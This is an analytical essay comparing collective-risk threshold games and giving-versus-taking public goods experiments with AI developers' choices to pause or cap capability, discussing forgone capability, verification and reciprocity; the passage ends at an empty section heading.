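# AI restraint as forgone capability rather than contributed money

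## Threshold games and the choice before AI developers

Restraint in artificial intelligence (AI) means that a developer builds less capable systems than it could, or builds them later, usually so that safety work can keep up. A developer weighing restraint is somewhat like a country deciding whether to cut its emissions, because whoever acts makes a sacrifice that benefits everyone. Economists and psychologists have studied such problems for decades by having people play simple games for real money, and some of the best-known games simulate climate negotiations.

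### Public goods and free riding

A public good, such as clean air or a stable climate, is a benefit that people enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it. This gives each person a reason to free ride, which means letting others pay.

*Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual laboratory form of a public goods game. Each player may pay a fixed sum into a pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor larger than one and smaller than the number of players, then splits the result evenly among all players, including those who paid nothing. With four players and a factor of two, a euro paid in becomes two euros, and each player receives fifty cents. The group gains a euro, but the payer loses fifty cents. So a player who cares only about their own money pays nothing, whatever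 the others do, and if everyone reasons this way the pool stays empty. Cooperation means doing one's part for the shared goal, and defection means gaining privately by not doing it. The game is a prisoners' dilemma because defecting always leaves the individual better off, although everyone would be better off if all cooperated than if all defected.

### Adding a target

In a threshold public-goods game, players receive a benefit only if their total contributions reach a set target. The collective-risk dilemma is a threshold game in which the benefit is avoiding a probable loss. Each player starts with an endowment, *e*, and pays a nonrefundable part of it, *c*, into a common account. If the total paid reaches the target, *T*, each player goes home with *e* − *c*. If it falls short, each player loses that remainder with probability *p*, and so takes home (1 − *p*)(*e* − *c*) on average.

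Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, ran the original experiment with 30 groups of six students. Each student had €40 and played ten rounds, paying €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account each time. The target was €120 per group, or €20 per student if split evenly. If a group missed the target, each member risked losing whatever they had left. The chance of loss was 90% for ten groups, 50% for another ten and 10% for the last ten. Five groups reached the target at 90% risk, one at 50% and none at 10%.

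Those success rates are easier to interpret alongside what a player stood to gain. A payment of *c* changes the outcome only if the others are short of *T* by no more than *c*. It then replaces an average of (1 − *p*)*e* with a certain *e* − *c*, which is better on average if *c* is less than *pe*. The payment is wasted if the others have already reached *T* or if the total will fall short even with it. With €40 at stake, *pe* is €36 at the 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 10%.

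At 10% risk, missing the target made financial sense, because a player who paid nothing kept €36 on average, while one who paid a fair share of a successful effort kept €20. At 50%, the two amounts were equal. Only the groups facing the 90% risk had a clear common interest in reaching the target, and half of them missed it.

They could miss it because the game has two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, at that level of risk. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The ten rounds can be simplified to a single decision. If all six players pay €20, anyone who drops out lowers the total to €100 and trades a sure €20 for an average of €4, so nobody wants to drop out. If nobody pays, a player who gave their whole €40 would still leave the group €80 short, so nobody wants to start. Which outcome a group reaches depends on what its members expect of each other,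 which makes this a coordination game rather than a prisoners' dilemma.

*The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) derives a simple condition for how much confidence in the others a player needs: contributing pays when the probability of tipping the total, multiplied by the probability of the loss, exceeds the share of the endowment that the contribution costs. This is slightly stricter than the *e* − *c* formula would imply, because in the paper's version a contributor bears the cost even when disaster takes the endowment as well. For a player asked to give half of their money against a 90% risk, the probability of being decisive has to be above about 56%, which is a lot to expect when players cannot talk to each other.

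### When nobody knows the target

Milinski's students knew the exact target. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players do not, using 400 students in groups of ten. The players bought poker chips for a joint project. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the target, each member lost a fixed €15, whereas Milinski's players had risked losing all their remaining money. Before choosing, each player made a nonbinding proposal for the group total and a nonbinding pledge of their own contribution.

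With a known target of 150 chips, eight groups out of ten reached it. When the target was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. In a third version, Barrett and Dannenberg fixed the loss at €15 and made every target between 100 and 200 chips equally likely, with a spinning wheel picking one after the players had chosen. Cooperation collapsed, with the average group buying 77 chips. Only one group in ten passed 100, and its chance of disaster was still 93%. A fourth version, with both the loss and the target uncertain, went about as badly.

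The players' proposals were higher than under a known target (166 chips on average, against 152), and so were their pledges, but 82% of players gave less than they had pledged.

Cooperation collapses when the target is uncertain because no single chip is known to be decisive. If a group has 149 chips and knows it needs 150, the last chip costs its buyer €1 and saves that buyer €15. If the target instead lies somewhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, plus the 5 cents that every chip returns, so players have no financial reason to spend the €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so the group would still do best to buy all 200. The uncertainty has turned the coordination game back into a prisoners' dilemma.

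This happens at a width of 15.8 chips, where the €15 loss divided by the width of the range equals the €0.95 net cost of an expensive chip. Full cooperation is an equilibrium if the range is narrower than that, but the only equilibrium is to buy nothing if it is wider. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with three intermediate ranges and compared the results with two sets from 2012.

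| Possible targets (chips) | Groups certain to escape the loss | Average group total | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 153.5 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 117.4 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 112.9 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 | 18% |

The results changed at the predicted point. The six groups in the second row that were not certain to escape still had at least a 30% chance. No group in the third row had any chance, because even the group that bought the most chips, 139, was one short of the lowest possible target. Players past that point gave too little to escape, but still far more than the zero that pure self-interest implies, partly because ten of their chips were so cheap.

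I read this as evidence that uncertainty can prevent cooperation, not that it always does, and later experiments support that reading. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews this literature, reports that people cooperate less when the target is uncertain than when it is known, but more than when there is no threshold. The dividing line also depends on the size of the loss. Had the loss been €150 instead of €15, with everything else the same, the line would have been at about 158 chips, and full cooperation would have been an equilibrium even with the target anywhere between 100 and 200. The effect of uncertainty depends on its width relative to the size of the loss and the cost of each additional chip.

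### What cooperating would mean for an AI developer

AI developers share the goal of avoiding a disaster that would hit all of them and everyone else. A developer that slows down makes such a disaster less likely, which also protects its rivals while they continue at full speed. The 1,171 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) described the result as strong competitive pressure on every company and every country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, which they believe do not yet exist.

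A developer can slow down in several ways. One is to delay a training run, the long and expensive computation in which a model acquires its abilities. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, did this in November 2026 when it postponed its next run by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that smaller-scale research inside Anthropic continued and would make up some of the lost time.

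A developer can also finish a model and withhold it. Usually that means not selling it, but a model that never reaches a customer can still help its makers to build the next one, so withholding it from the company's own researchers is a separate and possibly larger sacrifice. Anthropic announced an experimental version of this as well, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable successors, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

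Developers could instead accept a ceiling on computing power or on capability itself. A cap on computing power would limit the number of chips a developer runs or the amount of calculation that goes into one model. Its attraction is that both can be counted before training begins. But better methods get more capability from the same hardware, so capability can still rise under a fixed cap. The leaders of OpenAI have proposed limiting capability directly. Business Standard describes a limit on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before systems cross each successive threshold.

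Any of these ceilings must be set at a specific value, but nobody knows at what level of capability serious danger begins. Developers know less than the students in Magdeburg, who knew that the target lay between 100 and 200 and that every value was equally likely. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) notes that the earlier experiments all gave players known odds like these, and tests unknown odds instead. By Fernández Domingos and colleagues' summary, cooperation suffers especially badly when the odds are unknown.

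Developers could agree on a line of their own. That would give them something to coordinate on, but they would have less reason to keep to it than players had to meet the known target in the experiments. A player who left the group one chip short of 150 brought the loss on everyone, including themselves. A developer that goes slightly past an agreed line may well suffer nothing, because negotiators chose the line and the danger need not start there. Barrett and Dannenberg similarly suspect that climate negotiators wanted scientists to set the threshold because a political one would not be credible.

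Better tests of dangerous capabilities could narrow the range, but the 2014 results suggest that narrowing it part of the way may help very little. Reducing the range from 100 chips to 20 raised the average contribution by half, yet every group still failed to avert the disaster. If a developer believes the disaster would destroy it, cooperation might be stable even under wide uncertainty. But a developer may also give up far more than a euro with each further step of restraint, which would reduce the uncertainty that cooperation can withstand. Without some idea of both the loss from a disaster and the sacrifice that restraint requires, we can't tell from the experiments whether AI developers would cooperate.

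*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the developers' choice directly, as a game between two firms. Each firm chooses a speed of development, from zero (a pause) to one (a race), while a safety threshold advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. For intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, much as paying and not paying both were for Milinski's students. The firms in this model know where the threshold is, which makes their problem easier than the one real developers face.

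AI developers, however, have no common account to pay into. A firm that slows down gives up the profit that greater capability would have brought it, and the danger depends on the firm that is furthest ahead rather than on the total of everyone's contributions. In Milinski's game, a generous player could cover for a stingy one by paying €4 in a round where the other paid nothing. It is hard to see how a developer could do the same for a rival that has decided to race. It is therefore unclear whether a game about paying money into a pot still describes the choice of a company that cooperates by not building something.

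## How holding back differs from paying in

A player in Milinski's game cooperates by paying in, which means handing over money or another resource they already hold. A developer that postpones a training run cooperates by holding back, which means not taking, producing or building something it could have. An economist may well object that these are the same thing, because both involve an opportunity cost, the value of the best option given up. The player who pays €20 goes without whatever the money would have bought, and the developer goes without the income that a better model would have earned.

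Economists routinely count forgone gains as costs, alongside cash payments. *Thinking like an economist 5*, a note on public funding for conservation on farms, considers a farmer who switches land from highly profitable crops to less profitable trees. The farmer may not pay anyone, but the note calls ignoring the opportunity cost of the land "a crucial omission". Parson and Zeckhauser (1995), in *Cooperation in the Unbalanced Commons*, list controlling weapons proliferation, which consists largely of not building or selling weapons, together with financing international organisations, as collective goods that benefit all states but that states must provide individually.

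The objection is about more than vocabulary, because a game of paying in can become a game of holding back without anyone's payoff changing.

### One game in two versions

If we again treat Milinski's game as a single decision, six players with €40 each must pay in a total of €120, or each faces a probability *p* of losing the money they kept.

In the taking version, the players start with nothing, and each may take up to €40 from a pool of €240. If they take more than €120 in total, each loses everything they took with probability *p*. Nobody gets the money left in the pool, just as nobody gets a payment back in the original.

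A player who pays *c* euros in the paying version corresponds to one who takes *w* = 40 − *c* euros in the taking version. Across six players, the total taken is €240 minus the total paid, so the group pays at least €120 exactly when it takes at most €120. If the group succeeds, the player goes home with the same amount in both versions, since 40 − *c* = *w*. If it fails, the player's average payoff is also the same, since (1 − *p*)(40 − *c*) = (1 − *p*)*w*.

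Every combination of choices leads to the same payoffs in both versions, so the equilibria match. At 90% risk, the paying version has two stable outcomes, in which either everyone pays €20 or nobody pays. The corresponding outcomes in the taking version are everyone taking €20 and everyone taking €40.

Cartwright, Stepanova and Xue (2019), in *Impulse balance and framing effects in threshold public good games*, show the same for games in which each player makes a yes-or-no choice. Requiring at least *t* contributors from a group of *n* players is equivalent to allowing at most *n* − *t* withdrawals. In one of their examples, each of five players holds 60 points, and everyone receives 185 if at least three contribute. If exactly three contribute, they end up with 185 each and the other two with 245. The result is the same if each player's 60 points start in a common fund and two players withdraw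 theirs. A player who looks only at the payoffs has no reason to distinguish the two versions, but Sonnemans, Schram and Offerman (1998) found in *Public good provision and public bad prevention* that people do not always treat them alike.

A pool that anyone can draw on is a commons, where the user alone enjoys the benefit and everyone shares the damage. This differs from a public good, which benefits everyone at the contributor's cost. Some descriptions of the collective-risk dilemma mix the two. In *Excessive abundance of common resources deters social responsibility* (2014), the players' initial money comes out of the common pool, so paying in amounts to returning some of what they took.

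The objection is right that calling something "holding back" does not make it a different problem, because we can always restate restraint as a payment equal to the most a party could have taken minus what it took. But the restated game is the same as Milinski's only if what the parties take behaves like euros in a laboratory, and AI capability differs from euros in at least six ways.

### What the proof takes for granted

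In the proof, a kept euro is worth one euro whatever the other five players keep, so a player who pays €20 knows that the payment costs €20, even if they don't know whether it will achieve anything. By contrast, an oil producer that pumps one barrel less gives up the price of a barrel, which depends on how much everyone else pumps. AI developers are in a similar position. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, development has no direct cost, and a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at the rate exp(α*A* − β*B*). With α and β both positive, a firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. A firm therefore can't work out how much profit a pause will cost without predicting what its rival will do.

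The proof also assumes that players care only about their own payoffs. This fails if capability has positional value, which comes from having more of it than a rival. The oil producer's barrel need not have positional value, since its owner can care about the price without caring about outselling anyone. Positional value makes it worse to hold back alone, because the rival pulls ahead, but it also reduces what players lose if they all hold back instead of all racing. If α equalled β in Fudenberg and Koh's formula, profit would depend only on a firm's lead, and two equal firms that both stopped would give up nothing, whereas six players who each pay €20 in Milinski's game are all €20 poorer, however fairly they share the burden. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so firms that advance in step both earn more, and they would forgo that gain by pausing together.

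*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, includes positional value in a model of two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. The model's "winner's advantage" runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes everything. It depends partly on how hostile the states are and how quickly winning turns into military power. A mutual pause is easier to sustain in the model when this advantage is smaller. Money has some positional value too, since a state that pays into a fund has less to spend on its army, but the amounts would have to be very large to matter in the same way.

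Another difference is that a defector in the paying version fails to help prevent a disaster that is already coming, while a defector in the taking version helps cause one. This doesn't affect the arithmetic as long as the group stays at six, but it matters if a seventh person arrives with €40 and refuses to cooperate. If the group is building a dike that costs €120, the other six can still build it. If the group is drawing on a water supply that fails once people take more than €120 worth, the newcomer's €40 leaves only €80 for the other six. A new AI developer is like the newcomer drawing water, because its systems can add to the danger even if it has never been part of an agreement.

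The water supply still depends on the total, so the six could rescue it by taking less. A similar rescue may not be possible with AI. Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts global public goods by how many countries need to cooperate, and a review by Anomaly (2009) gives some of its examples. One country could build a missile system that diverts an asteroid. Slowing climate change takes effort from some or most countries, but small ones can stay out without much effect. Eradicating polio requires every country. AI restraint is closer to eradicating polio if the danger comes from the leading firm, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a pause by the firm behind does not reduce the current risk.

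Even a pause by the leader does not remove a danger that already exists. If the leader is a distance *D* above the safety threshold and safety advances at speed *g*, safety takes a time of *D*/*g* to catch up, and a disaster can happen at any point until then. For example, if firms are one year of full-speed development past the threshold and safety advances at half their top speed, they would face two years of risk while building nothing, though the risk would fall as safety catches up. In Milinski's game, by contrast, the danger is gone once the group reaches the target.

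A euro paid into Milinski's account also stays there. For a game in which players take from a pool to match this over several rounds, players must not be able to take money in a later round that they left in the pool earlier. AI developers are under no such rule, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can resume development whenever they like. Any safety research done during a pause remains after it ends, but the developer has to decide again each month whether to continue the pause.

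Theory and experiment both suggest that people cooperate more easily when contributions can't be taken back. In *Dynamic Free Riding with Irreversible Investments* (2014), Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey model people who build up a shared good over time. If nobody can take a contribution back, the best stable level of the good approaches the efficient level as people become more patient. If people can take contributions back, many inefficient levels are stable however patient they are. In a laboratory test that the same three economists report in *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem* (2016), groups sustained less of the good when members could take contributions back.

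An advantage of cooperation that has to be renewed is that each party can respond to a defector by stopping too. If cooperation can only increase, the most anyone can do is refuse to increase it further. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study two players who can never reduce their cooperation. Even in the best symmetric equilibrium, the players raise it gradually and, when payoffs are smooth, never reach the efficient level, however patient they are. A pause that either side can end tomorrow is less secure than a payment, but each side's ability to end it helps deter the other from defecting.

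That threat is only useful if each side can see what the other is doing. In the laboratory, anyone who knows that the allowance is €40 can subtract what a player took to find what the player left. Nobody knows the equivalent allowance for an AI developer. An outsider who sees no new model cannot tell whether the developer held back, tried and failed, or is using a better model in secret. Fudenberg and Koh study firms that see each other's capabilities only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes breaking a pause more tempting. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post on artificial general intelligence, draws a similar contrast with overfishing, where everyone can see a fishery collapse, while one AI developer's lead is largely invisible to the other.

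Forgone capability is the AI capability that a developer could have built or used by a given date but did not, along with the income and power it would have brought. The developer may not know how much it is giving up, because if it cancels a training run, it never learns what the model would have been able to do. A farmer who plants trees instead of crops, by contrast, can look up what the land earned last year.

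Uncertainty about a threshold might make restraint easier. In Roussel and colleagues' model, moderate uncertainty about what level of capability superintelligence requires widens the range of conditions in which pausing is rational, because neither state can be sure that racing would win it anything. Uncertainty had the opposite effect on Barrett and Dannenberg's players, who stopped cooperating when they did not know where the danger began.

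### Emission cuts, climate finance and safety research

Many real contributions combine paying in with holding back. One way to separate the two is to ask whether cooperating leaves a party with less of whatever causes the danger than it would otherwise have had.

By this test, a country that cuts its own emissions is largely holding back, because it burns less coal, oil and gas. But it also pays for replacements, so a country that swaps a coal plant for a wind farm still has electricity and gives up only the difference in price. That difference can decide whether cooperation succeeds. Anomaly suggests that countries did better at protecting the ozone layer than at slowing climate change partly because ozone-damaging chemicals had cheap and effective substitutes, while low-emission energy was, in 2009, much more expensive. An AI developer has no obvious substitute that would give it the same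 income and power as a more capable model without the same danger.

A country that finances emission cuts abroad pays in. Its own emissions stay the same, and it could send the money without changing how its people live. The country that receives the money may be holding back, for example by closing a coal plant early, and the payment covers some of what it gives up.

A laboratory that funds safety research pays in, and whether it also holds back depends on where the money comes from. If it would otherwise have spent the money on chips for training, the grant leaves it with a less capable model. If it can easily raise more money from investors, its capability work may continue unchanged.

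A laboratory that moves computing power from capability to safety both holds back and contributes, because it has a limited number of chips at any given moment. If it has 100 chips for capability and moves ten, safety researchers gain ten and 90 remain for the next model. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, this would narrow the gap between capability and safety by slowing the first and speeding up the second, although their model can't represent this because safety advances at a fixed speed that firms can't change.

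The table gives a rough comparison.

| | Cutting own emissions | Financing cuts abroad | Funding safety research | Moving chips to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cost depend on rivals? | Somewhat, through trade | Hardly | Hardly | Yes |
| Does it give up positional value? | Some | Little | Little | Potentially a lot |
| Does defecting add to the danger? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Does it last once done? | Only if the country keeps it up | Yes, if the new plant keeps running | Yes | The research does, the slowdown may not |
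| Can others observe it? | Mostly | Yes | Partly | With difficulty |
| Is its size known in advance? | Roughly | Yes | Yes | The chips are, the forgone capability is not |

Climate policy therefore includes both paying in and holding back. AI restraint differs sharply from climate finance and the laboratory games, but much less from emission cuts, which also require people to forgo profitable activities that cause harm.

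Holding back does not set AI apart from climate change as a whole. *Why AGI is not like climate change* contrasts AI with pollution and overfishing, but cooperating on either of those also means holding back. The post therefore has to rely on other differences, and it names two besides poor visibility. Overfishing shrinks the catch that tempts people to overfish, while the prize for AI capability does not run out. An AI race may also have only one decisive round, which would leave no later chance to punish a defector. The claim about a single round seems too strong as a general rule, since firms that watch each other can change speed many times before anyone wins. The post also concedes that the prize may not be real, because a developer that races is more likely to lose control of what it builds.

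### A model in which AI developers pay in

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) applies the standard threshold game to AI to study when researchers and organisations will follow voluntary ethics guidelines. Such guidelines were very common by then, but nobody could enforce them.

In LaCroix and Mohseni's model, 100 individuals form random groups, and each starts with an endowment of 1. Cooperators give up a share *c* of it. If a large enough fraction of the group cooperates, nobody loses anything more. If not, everyone in the group loses a share *m* of their endowment with probability *r*. In a failed group, a cooperator ends up with 1 − *rm* − *c* on average, and a defector with 1 − *rm*. LaCroix and Mohseni say that *c* can stand for extra effort, such as taking additional precautions, or for an opportunity cost, such as refusing a lucrative project that would break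 the rules. The formulas are the same for both, so paying in and holding back are equivalent in the model by assumption.

Each individual compares itself with a random other member of the population and tends to copy whichever strategy earned more, rather than calculating its best move. Some changes in strategy are random. In the simulations, cooperation does better when cooperators give up little, groups are small, the expected loss *rm* is large and success requires a smaller fraction of cooperators. Cooperation can still fail when cooperators give up little, and in many cases almost everyone ends up defecting. LaCroix and Mohseni recommend reducing what cooperators must give up, working in small voluntary groups, estimating the risks accurately and not bundling many rules together.

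Group size matters because it changes how often one member decides the outcome. Fernández Domingos and colleagues' condition applies here too, with *rm* as the expected loss and *c* as the cost. Suppose success requires half of a group to cooperate, and half of the population cooperates. The model's formulas then imply that a member of a pair decides the outcome 50% of the time, and a member of a group of 20 only about 18%. With *rm* at 0.5, cooperating is worthwhile in a pair if it costs less than 25% of the endowment, but in a group of 20 only if it costs less than about 9%.

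Small groups have this advantage only if each group faces its own disaster. In the model, two laboratories that both cooperate are safe whatever the other 98 individuals do, but two real laboratories that slowed down would still be exposed to a catastrophe caused by somebody else. The advice to work in small groups makes sense for professional norms, which were LaCroix and Mohseni's subject, but not for a danger that everyone shares.

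The model can come closer to that situation if all developers belong to one group and a single defector makes the group fail. Suppose there are five developers who each cooperate 90% of the time. The fifth developer's choice matters only when the other four all cooperate, which happens about 66% of the time. It would therefore cooperate if its sacrifice, *c*, were less than 0.66 times the expected loss, *rm*. If that loss is close to everything the developer has, it would cooperate even if the sacrifice were large.

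LaCroix and Mohseni's model leaves out competition between laboratories. In the model, a laboratory that turns down a defence contract loses *c*, but no competitor takes the contract and becomes stronger. Within any group, a defector earns exactly *c* more than a cooperator, however many others defect. Raising *c* would not fix this, because the loss from holding back needs to depend on what the others do. LaCroix and Mohseni also assume that anyone who promises to cooperate does, so the model omits the problem of distinguishing real restraint from hidden defection.

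They present their results as tentative hypotheses, but the finding that cooperation is more likely when it requires less sacrifice seems safe enough. For AI developers, the most direct way to reduce that sacrifice may be an agreement that slows their rivals too, since a developer loses less ground when everyone stops than when it stops alone. The model cannot show this, because *c*, the amount a cooperator gives up, stays the same however many others cooperate.

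## Experiments on giving and on refraining from taking

Paying in and holding back are equivalent for players who care only about their own payoffs. Most people also care about how others treat them and what others think of them, so they might cooperate less in one version than the other even with the same money at stake. Economists and psychologists have been testing this since at least the 1980s, mostly with public goods games that have no threshold.

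### The same game from two starting points

*Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons* (Gächter, Kölle and Quercia, 2017) reports one of the most detailed comparisons. In the giving version, called Provision, each of four players starts with 20 tokens and may put any number of them into an empty pool. In the taking version, called Maintenance, the pool starts with 80 tokens and each player may withdraw up to 20.

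A token is worth one money unit to a player who holds it at the end, while a token in the pool is worth 0.4 units to each of the four players. Giving a token, or leaving one in the pool, therefore makes a player 0.6 units worse off and the group as a whole 0.6 units better off. Everyone earns 32 units if all the tokens end up in the pool and 20 if none do. The group has no target to reach, so a player always earns more by keeping or taking tokens.

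The players were 876 students at the University of Nottingham, each of whom saw only one version. Some made a single decision. Others played 27 rounds without knowing in advance how many there would be, either in groups that changed every round or with the same three partners throughout. In a final series, fixed partners could also punish each other. The table shows how many of the 80 tokens were in the pool after the players had chosen, averaged over all rounds.

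| Series | Students | Giving version | Taking version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | 288 | 32.6 | 23.8 |
| 27 rounds, changing groups | 256 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| 27 rounds, fixed groups | 160 | 16.9 | 10.6 |
| 27 rounds, fixed groups, with punishment | 172 | 44.1 | 43.1 |

In the one-decision series, players gave 41% of what they could have given, but left only 30% of what they could have taken. The pool ended up with less than a tenth of its maximum in 23% of the taking groups and in none of the giving groups.

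When groups changed every round, cooperation collapsed in both versions and the gap between them almost disappeared. The gap persisted among fixed partners, who started at 41.3 tokens in the giving version and 27.7 in the taking version. Playing with the same people roughly doubled average cooperation in the giving version but made no statistically clear difference in the taking version. This is discouraging for AI restraint, because one might hope that facing the same few rivals repeatedly would help developers cooperate.

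Without punishment, however, neither version went well. Even fixed partners who could give lost almost four fifths of what the pool could have held.

### Why people return a gift more readily than restraint

Before the main game, Gächter and colleagues asked each player to fill in a table showing how much they would give or take for every possible average choice by the other three. In each group, one randomly chosen player's answer in the table counted for real money, so players had a reason to answer honestly.

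Conditional cooperators, who cooperate more when others do, made up 64% of players in the giving version but only 42% in the taking version. Free riders, who defect whatever the others do, made up 17% and 28% respectively. With fewer conditional cooperators, one player's restraint prompts less restraint from the others.

Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2022) followed this up in *Preferences and perceptions in Provision and Maintenance public goods*, which reports four laboratory and online experiments involving 2,105 people. In a replication with 703 American online workers, players contributed 52% of the maximum in the giving version and left 39% in the taking version. These workers were more cooperative than the students, but the pattern was similar. In the giving version, 80% were conditional cooperators and 8% were free riders, compared with 67% and 17% in the taking version.

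Some apparent conditional cooperators may match other people's contributions only because they wrongly believe that matching earns them the most money. To test this, the researchers paid 696 new students to answer eight questions about the game before playing it. Confusion was more common in the giving version, where 13% made this mistake, compared with 5% in the taking version.

Misunderstanding therefore probably explains some of the extra cooperation in the giving version, but not most of it. When the researchers excluded players who had made mistakes, the gap between the giving and taking versions in the share of conditional cooperators shrank only from 17 percentage points to between 10 and 15, depending on which mistakes they counted. The gap in free riders hardly changed.

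Perceived kindness may explain more. Gächter and colleagues asked 586 people who had not played to rate players' behaviour from very unkind to very kind. The raters judged contributing tokens to be kinder than leaving the same number in the pool, although the payoffs are identical. They also judged contributing nothing to be more unkind than taking everything. People apparently see more kindness or unkindness in what others do with their own tokens than in what they do with a common pool.

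Theories in which people care only about the final distribution of money can't explain this, because the distribution is the same in both versions. The theory of revealed altruism explains it better. It holds that people respond more strongly to an act that changes the status quo than to a failure to act, so contributing earns more gratitude than leaving the pool alone.

The same theory implies that taking should provoke more anger than failing to give, but the raters reported the opposite. In an earlier draft of the 2022 paper, Gächter and colleagues concluded that revealed altruism comes closest to explaining their results "despite some inconsistencies", and this seems to be one of them.

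If restraint earns little gratitude, a developer that quietly delays a model may get less in return than one that pays for something its rivals can use. Announcing the delay might help by making it seem more like an action, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Punishment closes the gap

When players could punish each other, their behaviour came closer to what revealed altruism predicts. In the final Nottingham series, each player could spend up to five money units on punishing each of the others, and every unit spent cost its target three. In the taking version, players more heavily punished those who cooperated less than they did, and the punished players changed their behaviour more. As the table shows, cooperation rose to about 44 tokens in the giving version and 43 in the taking version.

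*Peer Punishment in Repeated Isomorphic Give and Take Social Dilemmas* (Ramalingam, Morales and Walker, 2018) found something similar with 188 students at the University of East Anglia. Groups of four played ten rounds without punishment, then 20 more in which some groups could punish. In those 20 rounds, groups without punishment averaged 41.9 tokens out of 80 when giving and 30.1 when taking. With only 23 such groups, a simple comparison can't rule out chance, but the difference is statistically significant after adjusting for what each group did in the previous round.

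Among groups that could punish, the averages were 63.1 tokens when giving and 69.2 when taking, which is not a reliable difference. Punishing costs both sides money, so more cooperation does not guarantee higher earnings. Ramalingam and colleagues found that the option to punish increased earnings in the taking version but not in the giving version.

Restraint therefore seems to depend on enforcement more than giving does, but enforcement can make up for the difference. However, the players could see who had taken too much, which AI developers often can't do.

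### Other experiments disagree

The wider literature is mixed. According to Ramalingam and colleagues, a 2015 survey by Cox and Stoddard of public goods games without thresholds shows more cooperation with giving in eight of the ten papers that found a difference. But this count leaves out papers that found no difference, and studies by psychologists are more evenly divided. *Give what you can, take what you need* (Wyszynski and Bauer, 2022) cites six studies in which people cooperated more when giving, six in which they cooperated more when taking, and four with little or no difference.

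One of those four deserves particular weight because it sampled a much broader group than the usual students. Fosgaard and colleagues (2017) studied 2,042 people representative of the Danish population. They found fewer conditional cooperators in the taking version, as in Nottingham, but little or no difference in how much people actually cooperated.

Chance could account for some of the disagreement. Gächter and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments by drawing 60 players per version from their own data, since 60 is a typical sample size in this literature. Cooperation was lower with taking in 70% of the simulations, and it was 11% lower in the median simulation. A researcher running one experiment of that size would therefore have about a 30% chance of finding no difference or one in the opposite direction, even if the real effect were the same as in Nottingham. Mixed results are thus compatible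 with a real difference, but the simulations can't show that it exists elsewhere, because all the players came from Nottingham.

The timing of decisions may matter too. Ramalingam and colleagues report that Cox, Ostrom, Sadiraj and Walker (2013) found no significant difference between giving and taking when everyone chose at once, but significantly less cooperation with taking when some players chose after seeing what others had done. (Walker co-wrote both papers.) This fits the idea that people reciprocate gifts more than restraint, since the players who choose later have something to reciprocate. Reciprocating observed choices cannot be the whole explanation, because the Nottingham students differed even when they made a single decision without seeing anyone else's. They did have expectations about the others, though, and a conditional cooperator can respond to those.

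Experiments described as comparing giving and taking have also varied different things. Gächter and colleagues point out that the line of research that includes Andreoni (1995) varies whether the instructions emphasise the benefit of contributing or the harm of not contributing. Many papers cite Andreoni for the finding that people are more selfish when they take, but this research is better evidence of how people react to a description of harm than of restraint.

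Khadjavi and Lange (2015) varied whether players could give, take, or do both. In Ramalingam and colleagues' summary, players who could do both cooperated about as much as those who could only give, and more than those who could only take. This may be partly because players who can only take have no way to be generous, since the best they can do is leave things as they are. If that is right, a laboratory that slows down and also moves chips to safety research might encourage more cooperation than one that only slows down.

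### Breaking a rule

The choice is slightly different for a developer that has joined an agreement, because it must decide whether to keep a rule it has accepted. Wyszynski and Bauer studied this choice with 202 online workers, telling them that they belonged to communities of 100. Givers started with between 1,200 and 2,000 points and had to agree to give away everything above 1,000. Takers started with between 0 and 800 and had to agree to take only enough to reach 1,000. The experimenters divided the common account equally at the end, so everyone would finish with 1,600 points if they all kept the rule.

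Among the givers, 32.7% broke the rule, compared with 49.5% of the takers. Those who broke it cheated by similar amounts, averaging 386 points when giving and 426 when taking. Nearly half the takers thus broke a promise they had made moments earlier, which is discouraging for voluntary agreements on restraint.

But this comparison is less well controlled than the Nottingham one. The experimenters ran the giving version in December 2020 and the taking version two weeks later, so they did not assign people to versions at random. The temptation was also unequal. A giver with 1,200 points could keep at most 200 too many, while a taker who needed 200 could withdraw as many as 1,200. Among takers who needed 200, 80% broke the rule, compared with 21% of those who had started with nothing. Givers showed no such pattern, and Wyszynski and Bauer do not explain the result.

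### Games with a threshold

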